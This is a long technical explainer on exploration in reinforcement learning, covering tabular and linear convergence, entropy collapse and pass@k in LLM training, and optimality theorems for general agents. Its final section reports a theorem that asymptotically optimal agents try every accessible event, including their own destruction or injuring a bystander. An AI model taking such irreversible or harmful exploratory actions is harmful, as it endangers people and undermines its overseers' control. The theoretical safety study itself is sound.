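The conflict is worst for the schedules that made tabular SARSA optimal. GLIE exploration must become greedy in the limit, and as the temperature falls to zero, $K$ grows without bound. Melo and colleagues see little hope of meeting the smoothness condition with exploration that fades to zero. Their proof for linear approximation also requires a minimum probability for every action, which fading exploration removes.

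These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the field example, SARSA that revises its policy at every step settles at any fixed temperature above zero if its step sizes shrink, because the estimate for harvesting falls whenever the agent harvests too often. Some experiments support this. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports that linear SARSA chattered with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, which make the policy far from smooth, but that the chattering disappeared after some time when the step sizes decreased. Zhang and colleagues, however, cite older experiments in which chattering persisted under a decaying step size, so shrinking the steps is worth trying but may not work.

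Even if learning converges to a single limit, that limit may not be a good policy. The field agent that settles at harvesting half the time earns 0.5 a step, no more than an agent that always rests. Harvesting a quarter of the time would earn 0.5625, the most any fixed probability can earn without information about the field. Zou and colleagues describe the quality of smooth SARSA's limiting policies as an important open problem.

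For Q-learning with linear approximation, Melo and colleagues prove convergence only if the learning policy is fixed and its data already cover the greedy actions well. They concede that this condition will seldom hold in practice. If the features have the same overall size for every action, the condition requires a discount factor below about 0.71. More recent results need weaker assumptions but show convergence only to a bounded set. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) reports such a result for Q-learning when the agent mixes uniform exploration with Boltzmann exploration and adapts the temperature, and *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) gives convergence rates. The older examples of divergence therefore depend on how the agent explores.

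None of these results covers neural networks, whose estimates are not linear in the weights, so the designer has to rely on experiments such as the Atari and MuJoCo tests described earlier.

### How a language model explores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and together they fully determine the next state. After pretraining on large amounts of text, the model already assigns a probability to every next token. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model answers mathematics or programming problems and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

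No separate exploration rule is needed. The program samples answers from the model's own probabilities, so different attempts at the same problem differ. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of answers with positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

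Learning of this kind is mostly on-policy, because the model learns from text it has just written, so it can't learn from an answer it never samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, all rewards equal the average, so all advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all answers are wrong in 99.2% of groups of eight and 97% of groups of 32.

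A solution that needs many unlikely steps in a row is hard to reach by sampling, just as the end of the ten-state chain was hard to reach with ε-greedy exploration. Sampling can still be enough for language models because pretraining has already made many useful steps much more likely than they would be if tokens were chosen at random.

Developers control the variety of the answers in several ways. A higher sampling temperature makes the token probabilities more even, using the same formula as Boltzmann exploration with the network's token scores in place of Q-values. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out. A penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before training. Sampling larger groups of answers gives rare ones more chances to appear.

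### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a choice measures how spread out its probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens, 0.056 if one of the two has probability 0.99, and zero if the choice is certain. During reinforcement learning, a language model's average entropy often drops sharply and stays low. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls this entropy collapse and finds that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well when the collapse is more severe.

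Collapse does damage because rare behaviour is slow to recover. Suppose a model uses a method with 60% accuracy in 99% of its answers, and a better method with 90% accuracy in the other 1%. Only 8% of groups of eight answers contain the better method. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, the average update toward it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that use it. The update is 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%, and 2,500 times smaller if unlucky samples reduce the share to 0.01%. The model is then in much the same position as the greedy learner that abandoned the better of two arms after a few unlucky pulls.

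In terms of the two GLIE conditions, such a model has become greedy before it has explored enough. It still gives every token a probability above zero, but as with the schedule ε = 1/n², that does not guarantee enough exploration. The comparison ends there, because the GLIE theorem concerns tables of values for states that recur forever. A language model's states are mostly new, its weights are shared across them, its updates change probabilities directly, and its training stops after a limited number of steps. No theorem guarantees that it would find the best answers if its entropy fell more slowly.

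The obvious remedies have limited effect. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an entropy term with a fixed coefficient is also not enough.

Other papers try to identify the tokens that cause the collapse in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* traces it mainly to tokens with positive advantages and reduces it by changing their weight in training. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a narrower group, the tokens in correct answers whose predicted probability is already above a high threshold. The arithmetic supports this. With two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 0.99 to 0.995 lowers the entropy from 0.056 to 0.031, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50. In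 *UloRL*'s tests on three models, entropy gradually fell during ordinary training but rose when training excluded these high-probability tokens. This shows that they are an important cause of the collapse in those models. Higher entropy is not always better, though, since a model that chose its tokens uniformly at random would have the highest entropy.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that the choice of problems matters as well as the treatment of tokens, and combines a curriculum with token-level control. This is consistent with the calculation for failed groups, because no temperature setting helps much with a problem that the model almost never solves.

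### Does training find anything new?

If a language model learns only from its own samples, reinforcement learning might just make it repeat its better answers more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds in one attempt, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

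Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 56%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who reads one answer, but less useful to someone who can check hundreds.

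Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of their mathematical tests compared base models (Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion) with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions were better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k = 128$. As one training run progressed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

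With so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Several of these tests use AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. The coding results showed the same pattern, and programs are much harder to get right by guessing because they have to pass a set of tests.

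Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's solutions were already there in the base model. The base model could solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained model could, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. The probability result rests on answers to only two problems, so the overlap in solved problems is the better evidence.

They also tried the usual controls on exploration:

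| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 | Pass@k slightly higher, but the base model still overtakes at large $k$ |
| KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 | Similar pass@1, much lower pass@128 |
| Higher temperature after training, to match the base model's entropy | Pass@k slightly higher, but still below the base model |
| Six different training algorithms | Only small differences |

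In the temperature test, restoring the entropy did not restore the lost solutions, so entropy collapse does not fully explain their loss. Making the choices more random again does not bring back the particular rare choices that had led to a solution. The result for the KL penalty is surprising, since *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* lists such penalties among the methods that preserve entropy, but testing one penalty size in one setting can't settle the matter.

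Cai and colleagues agree with much of this but show that the limit can be raised. They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models. Their method raised it by 9.8 points and also improved pass@1 for every model.

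The method repeats three stages three times. It first samples 256 answers to each training problem to measure how hard the problem is for the current model. It then picks ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it to solve, and trains the model on worked solutions from a teacher. Finally, it applies GRPO to a range of problems chosen so that enough groups of sampled answers contain a correct one. Training on the teacher's solutions lets the model produce answers it could not sample before, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more likely.

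These gains are consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model solves. Both sets of results suggest that ordinary training on a model's own samples has trouble extending the model beyond what it can already solve. Because Cai and colleagues used a teacher, their results do not show that reinforcement learning alone could have produced the gains.

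More direct evidence supports the optimistic view. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve, and others in which researchers found improvements when they judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually let a model overtake its base model, and suggest that better exploration or interaction over several turns might help. They tested models of at most 32 billion parameters with the training methods of early 2025, so their results cannot establish a limit for larger models or longer training.

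Part of the disagreement is about what "could not sample" means. A model that gives every token a positive probability can in principle write any solution, so the dispute is about solutions too rare to appear in a realistic number of attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts will look unsolvable in 97% of tests with 256 samples. If training makes such a solution common, one side can say that the model could always produce it, and the other that the model has gained an ability. For a developer, this distinction matters less than how often the model finds the solution before training, because the model cannot earn a reward for a solution it never produces during training.

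## Learning in environments that need not repeat

The GLIE conditions don't help an agent that never meets the same state twice. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation partner never returns to an earlier point in the conversation. Programs that prove theorems or deal with other learners have the same problem. A separate branch of the theory concerns what exploration can achieve when situations need not repeat.

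### Histories instead of states

In general reinforcement learning, the agent's situation is its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. An MDP is the special case in which only the latest observation and action matter.

The agent knows only that the true environment belongs to some class. The class may be ten candidate mazes, or all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The second class includes environments whose rules change at step 1,000,000 and environments that depend on what the agent did at the start. The agent learns by ruling out candidates, which is hard when they differ only in the future.

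Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and the theory rescales values to the same range, so a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. Much depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Its horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the total discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps contain 99% of the weight however old the agent is. Under other discount functions, the horizon grows with age. (The literature calls this the effective horizon, but it is not the measure of difficulty by Laidlaw and colleagues.)

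### The Bayes-optimal agent

A natural design is to give every candidate environment $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu)$ and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\,\rho(h)}$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced the observations and rewards in the history $h$, given the agent's actions. The Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under these probabilities. It needs no exploration rule, because it explores whenever the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward it expects to give up by exploring.

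AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments. The prior probability it gives an environment falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program for that environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is designed to maximize expected reward averaged over all these environments. No computer can run it, because its prior and its plans are not computable.

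Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average gap from the optimal value goes to zero. Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not. A small example shows the reason. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent's prior probability that it pays 1 is $p$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying with A is worth 0.5. Trying B once and then keeping the better arm is worth

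$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.55\,p$$

which exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ is above 1/11. If $p$ is 5%, the agent never tries B. Pulling A gives no information about B, so $p$ stays at 5% forever. If B in fact pays 1, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, remark that Bayesian agents can fail in this way even when the class is finite and every candidate has a positive prior probability.

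### Why more evidence does not help

Orseau's theorem shows that no class that includes all computable deterministic environments is rich enough to keep the agent exploring. Leike proves it with an environment in which "exploit" gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing, while "explore" at step $t$ leads into a corridor. The corridor gives no reward and leads back only when all but a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight has passed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor is 66 steps long at step 1,000 and 132 steps long at step 1,000,000.

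The Bayes-optimal agent explores only finitely often. Suppose instead that it explored infinitely often. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which is at most $1/t$ each time the agent is about to enter the corridor, so at those times the estimate would approach zero. But the true environment is deterministic, so the agent's observations never contradict it, and its posterior probability never drops below its prior $w$. Under the agent's beliefs, exploiting forever is therefore worth at least $w/2$. The agent's own policy is optimal under those beliefs, so its estimated value is also at least $w/2$ and cannot approach zero.

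Let $t_0$ be a step after which the agent never explores again. Suppose a second environment is identical to the first up to $t_0$, but "explore" afterwards leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way. In the second, it has a gap of 0.5 at every step, so it fails all three senses of asymptotic optimality. The agent always gave this environment a positive probability, but not one high enough to justify another trip into the corridor. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

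*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to a possible bad choice of prior. The theorem is stronger, since it applies to every prior that gives each environment in the class positive probability. A bad prior can also prevent exploration. If the prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from some habit leads to zero reward forever, the agent will keep the habit as long as it yields some reward, and so never test that belief.

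A longer horizon makes the agent more willing to explore. In the two-armed example, the threshold for trying B is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which falls from 9% at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the horizon keeps growing as the agent ages, the threshold goes to zero and the agent eventually tries B whatever its prior. This agrees with a theorem by Hutter, which Leike cites. In finite MDPs where the agent can always get back to every state, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit, but not if its horizon is bounded.

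Whether the agent is wrong to stop exploring depends on the standard used to judge it. Under its own prior it is right to stop, because on average over the candidate environments, exploring further would lose more reward than it gains. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to become optimal in the long run in every environment of the class, however improbable that environment is under the prior. Leike prefers this second standard because the first depends entirely on the prior, and a suitable prior can make almost any computable policy look optimal. But an agent that meets the second standard has to explore even when, under its prior, it expects exploring to reduce its total reward.

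### Limits for deterministic agents

Orseau's theorem concerns one kind of agent. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results.

The first is that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal there if the discount function is computable. Suppose "work" gives a reward of 0.5 and "dig" gives 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent about to dig three times in a row has a value of at most $0.5 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.36, instead of 0.5. If its gap goes to zero, it must stop digging three times in a row after some step $T$. A second environment is identical until $T$, but from then on the third dig in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later dig. Digging from the start of such a run has a value of 0.81. The agent never digs three times in a row after $T$, so it never discovers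 these rewards, and its gap stays at 0.31 or more.

The second result is that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the program that computes the agent's next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent then receives 0 forever, although a reward of 1 was available at every step. Randomizing doesn't avoid the problem, because the environment could reward whichever of two actions the agent is less likely to take, and the agent would then average at most 0.5 per step. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about strong optimality, noting that a simple change extends the argument to randomized agents.

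Lattimore and Hutter do not think this second result matters much in practice, because the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the agent and the world is not usually designed to defeat a particular program. They add that if the environment is also a learning agent, the two could enter an arms race in which each becomes more and more complex.

The third result is that no deterministic agent is weakly optimal when the discount weight of step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$. Under this discounting the agent looks ever further ahead, because half of the weight that remains at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. To find out whether a long effort leads to reward, the agent may have to keep it up from step $t$ to step $2t$, which is half of all its steps so far. An agent that does this infinitely often can't bring its average gap to zero, and one that eventually stops doing it will miss some rewards.

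Lattimore and Hutter also found an agent that is weakly optimal under geometric discounting, the usual $\gamma^t$. It works as follows.

1. The agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class and uses the first one that agrees with its history as its model.
2. At step $i$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/i$. During the burst it acts at random for $\log i$ steps.
3. At all other times it follows the optimal policy for its model.

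The agent can only move down its list of models and can't pass the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model. If the policy for that model stayed worse than optimal for more than a vanishing share of the time, infinitely many exploration bursts would start when the policy was bad. In one of them, the agent would happen to take the right actions for long enough to see something that contradicts the model, so it would not have settled on it. The bursts themselves take up a vanishing share of the time. With natural logarithms, the agent can expect only about 95 exploratory steps in its first million.

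Such an agent can take extremely long to learn. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an average gap of 0.1, the proof relies on the agent randomly choosing about 37 correct actions in a row, which happens in roughly one of every $10^{11}$ bursts of random actions. If bursts occur at a rate of $1/i$, the number of steps needed for that many bursts has about 60 billion digits. The agent is also incomputable for the full class, because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list. With a source of random numbers, it is computable for some smaller classes, such as finite MDPs with fixed transitions and rational rewards.

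### Optimism in a finite class

If the class is finite, the agent doesn't need to explore at random. Sunehag and Hutter's agent picks the candidate with the highest value among those consistent with its history, follows the optimal policy for that candidate, and discards it when an observation contradicts it. In the two-armed example, the agent assumes that B gives a reward of 1 and tries it immediately. If B gives 0, the agent has lost 0.5 and chooses A from then on.

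When the environments are deterministic, this agent acts exactly optimally from some finite step onward. It has only finitely many candidates, so it eventually stops discarding them. From then on, it receives the rewards that its current candidate predicts, and that candidate predicts at least as much reward as the agent could get in the true environment. The candidate may still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take, but these errors no longer reduce the agent's reward.

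Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than $\eta$. With $N$ candidates and ordinary, unscaled values, it is at most

$$N\,\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(\eta(1-\gamma))\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

In each state of the ten-state chain from the section on time, either of the two actions could be the one that leads forward, which gives 1,024 candidates. With rewards scaled to at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is about 47,000 steps. The agent needs at most ten contradictions to learn the chain, because each one reveals the right action in one state. The bound is loose because it does not account for what the candidates have in common.

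Random environments rarely contradict a candidate outright. The agent therefore discards a candidate when that candidate assigns the history less than a fraction $z$ of the highest probability any candidate assigns it. With $N$ candidates, the chance of discarding the true environment through bad luck is at most $z(N-1)$. For 100 candidates, $z = 0.0001$ keeps this risk below 1%. Otherwise, the agent's value eventually gets and stays within any given distance of the optimal value. With some changes, the method extends to certain infinite classes that a finite number of candidates can approximate, such as MDPs with a fixed number of states.

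The method does not extend to all computable environments. In the work-or-dig example, for every step $k$ there is a candidate environment in which digging starts to bring reward after $k$. Three unrewarded digs in a row refute the candidates whose change should already have happened, but a candidate with a slightly later change is still consistent with the observations and still predicts 0.81. The optimistic agent would therefore dig forever and earn nothing.

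### Thompson sampling in general environments

Thompson sampling lets an agent act on unlikely possibilities without always acting on the most attractive one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that draws a new environment from the posterior once per horizon. The horizon includes a growing share of the discount weight.

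In the two-armed example, the Bayes-optimal agent ignored the 5% chance that B pays 1. The Thompson agent acts on that chance in 5% of its draws. If it draws every 44 steps, it first tries B after about 800 steps on average. If B then pays 0, the agent keeps pulling it until the next draw and loses 22, whereas the optimistic agent lost 0.5.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones, and any discount function, provided the class contains the true environment and the prior gives it positive probability. Leike explains the idea by dividing the candidate environments into three groups. The first contains candidates whose optimal policies also work well in the true environment, so the agent does well when it draws one of them. Candidates in the second group predict too much reward, and they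 lose probability when the agent draws them and earns less. Candidates in the third group predict too little. They may survive while the agent follows their policies, but they lose probability whenever the agent draws from the first group and earns more than they predicted. This keeps happening because the true environment is in the first group and keeps a positive probability. The actual proof works differently, because low rewards in a random environment may be bad luck.

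Committing to a whole horizon prevents strong optimality, as the two-step passage in the section on standards showed. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing again at every step could achieve strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but they did not prove this. Whether their agent is weakly optimal is also an open question. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper does not prove that.

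An agent with this guarantee can collect less reward in the short run. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.99 and, of 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm and gets 0.01 less per step than the best arm would give. A Thompson sampling agent that makes one pull for each sample from its posterior tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one. Its total reward is therefore lower than the Bayes-optimal agent's for about the first 5,000 steps and higher from then on.

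Other learners are an example of an environment that keeps changing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses Thompson sampling for players who do not know the rules of the game or the other players' policies. It proves that play converges to an equilibrium if every player's policy is optimal in mean over a suitably large class. The Bayes-optimal policy does not meet this condition in classes that large.

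### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen and colleagues settled whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, random ones included. Their agent, Inq, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but with some probability it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan for the next $m$ steps chosen to yield as much information as possible. Information here means the expected change in the agent's posterior, measured by KL divergence. At each step of an $m$-step expedition, the probability of following it is

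$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; c \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. The second makes the agent explore more when it has more to learn.

In the two-armed example, one pull of B removes all uncertainty. With $p$ at 5%, the expected gain is about 0.2, so with $c = 1$ the agent tries B with a probability of at least 0.2 at each step until it first pulls B. It then stops exploring, whereas a learner with ε = 1/t would continue.

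In the proof, Cohen and colleagues choose a prior with finite entropy, so the total expected information gain is finite and the probability of exploring must go to zero. But as long as some expedition was expected to yield much information, Inq would keep following it with a probability that did not go to zero. All expeditions must therefore eventually become uninformative, so the agent can predict the results of any plan of fixed length almost perfectly. Its Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and it takes that action nearly all the time.

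Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. Strong optimality requires this (see the section on standards), but it makes long expeditions very rare. Each step of a three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36, so the probability of completing all three is at most about one in 47,000. For ten steps it is at most one in $10^{30}$, unless other choices happen to match the plan.

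Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq on square grids with one dispenser, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is in its cell. They averaged each agent's results over 50 runs. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added phases of exploration. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

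All the agents planned only six steps ahead. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse on the larger grid because it often drew a world whose dispenser was beyond its planning range, and then moved at random. The result may therefore depend on the short planning range as well as on the exploration method. The tests show that information-seeking is practical for a small class of environments, but they can't test the theorem, which concerns unlimited time and expeditions of every length.

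*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, a newer agent with a slightly weaker guarantee. Its gap eventually stays below a chosen level instead of going to zero. AIQI requires a predictor with a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the predictor assigns the truth a positive probability.

### How the theorems fit together

The positive and negative results may look contradictory, but they make different assumptions.

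| Result | Environments | Discounting | Agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau | all computable | any computable | Bayes-optimal | not even weakly optimal |
| Lattimore and Hutter | deterministic, computable | any computable | deterministic | not strongly optimal |
| Lattimore and Hutter | deterministic, computable | any | deterministic, computable | not weakly optimal |
| Lattimore and Hutter | deterministic, computable | horizon grows in proportion to age | deterministic | not weakly optimal |
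| Lattimore and Hutter | deterministic, computable | geometric | random bursts, incomputable | weakly optimal |
| Sunehag and Hutter | finite class, deterministic | geometric | optimistic | exactly optimal after finite time |
| Sunehag and Hutter | finite class, random | geometric | optimistic | nearly optimal after finite time, with high probability |
| Leike and colleagues | any countable class | any | Thompson sampling | optimal in mean |
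| Cohen and colleagues | all computable | bounded horizon | randomized, incomputable | strongly optimal |

The first of Lattimore and Hutter's results does not apply to Inq because Inq randomizes. In the work-or-dig example, a deterministic agent either digs three times in a row infinitely often, which keeps opening the gap, or stops and misses the change. An agent that digs with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at each step $t$ completes a run of three with probability about $1/t$. It therefore completes infinitely many such runs, yet the expected loss of reward from its future exploration goes to zero. It digs with probability 1/10 at step 1,000 and 1/100 at step 1,000,000. Inq does the same for runs of every length, without knowing in advance which length matters.

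The optimistic agent is deterministic, but it considers only finitely many candidate environments, so they can't include a new one for every possible time of change. Thompson sampling can handle a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age because it only has to be optimal in mean. It may follow a single exploratory policy for half its life, as long as the probability of this goes to zero.

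The result on computability applies to all of these agents. An agent that is strongly or weakly optimal in all computable environments must be incomputable. Leike shows that a weakly optimal agent can be limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses at the next action that eventually settles on the right one, but never indicates when it has settled. A program that has to act at a particular moment can't wait for the guesses to settle, so a designer has to work with a smaller class of environments.

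Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that the bounded horizon is necessary too. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but if the horizon grows, it may grow faster than the agent can learn to predict that far ahead.

### The wrong door

Past losses don't affect whether an agent is asymptotically optimal, as the example of the inescapable "hell" in the section on standards showed. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, with nothing to indicate which is which. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Behind the wrong door, the agent has a gap of zero and is asymptotically optimal in every sense, but its regret grows by 1 per step.

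No method of exploration solves this problem. Any fixed first choice is wrong in one of the two possible environments, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of half the number of steps in each. Leike concludes that the general problem is not learnable, meaning that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment.

### When low regret follows

Leike and colleagues identify an assumption that excludes such doors. An environment is recoverable if

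$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Big|\,E_{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] - E_{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big]\,\Big| \to 0$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Imagine one agent that has acted optimally from the start and another that has followed the worst possible policy until step $t$. Both act optimally from then on. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values goes to zero as $t$ grows. With the two doors it stays at 1.

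Under this assumption, optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, provided the discount weights are also positive, decrease over time, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions. The theorem doesn't give a rate at which the average loss shrinks.

Under geometric discounting, an environment can fail to be recoverable even if the agent can always repair the damage it does. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it works, and an agent that breaks it needs ten steps without reward to repair it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value just after a breakdown is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, instead of 1. This difference is the same at step 1,000,000 as at step 10, so the environment is not recoverable.

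The difference shrinks if the horizon grows. Leike and colleagues give the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ as an example that meets their conditions. Under these weights, losing ten steps reduces the value by about 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. The same holds for any finite MDP in which the agent can always return to the good states.

The conditions for the two guarantees therefore conflict in environments where repairs take time, because the proof that Inq is strongly optimal requires a bounded horizon and the regret theorem requires a growing one. Inq may still have low regret with the broken machine, but this theorem doesn't establish it. Thompson sampling works with either kind of discounting, but meets only the weaker standard of optimality.

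Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have high regret, because it discounts. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever, while the other gives 0 for ten steps and then 1 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.35. The policy that maximizes discounted value takes the first door, and its regret after $T$ steps is $T - 20$ for any $T$ above 20.

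Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid actions it can't undo. In a large class of environments, it even gives the agent a reason to try them, since one of them might lead to the best reward. This leads to the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents in these environments end up destroyed or incapacitated.

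## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

SARSA learns to avoid an edge only after falling off it, because its estimate for a fatal action keeps its starting value until the agent takes that action. It can therefore make later accidents rarer but can't prevent the first one. On the cliff grid, a fall does no lasting harm because it only sends the agent back to the start, but a robot that breaks when it falls can't begin another episode.

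Letting exploration fade does not prevent a fatal mistake if the agent still explores enough to guarantee that it finds the best action. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a square where one of four actions is fatal, and explores on its $n$th visit with probability ε = 1/n. Even if the fatal action is never its greedy choice, it picks that action at random with probability $1/(4n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent eventually dies with probability 1. It has a 15% chance of surviving 1,000 visits and a 2.6% chance of surviving a million. With ε = 1/n², it survives forever with probability $2/\pi$, or 64%, but this schedule fails the first GLIE condition, so the agent may never find the best action.

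The convergence theorem for SARSA avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other, which much of the literature calls ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

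### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The danger extends beyond GLIE schedules and MDPs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general version for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the large class from the last section. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, as do values.

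The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, that the agent's value never approaches 1. This means no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

The theorem also requires a definition of accessibility. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some fixed plan of $k$ steps, started in that situation, would bring about the event with at least some fixed probability $p > 0$. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. The theorem states that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

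If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem covers any event, so it also applies when the event is the agent injuring a bystander.

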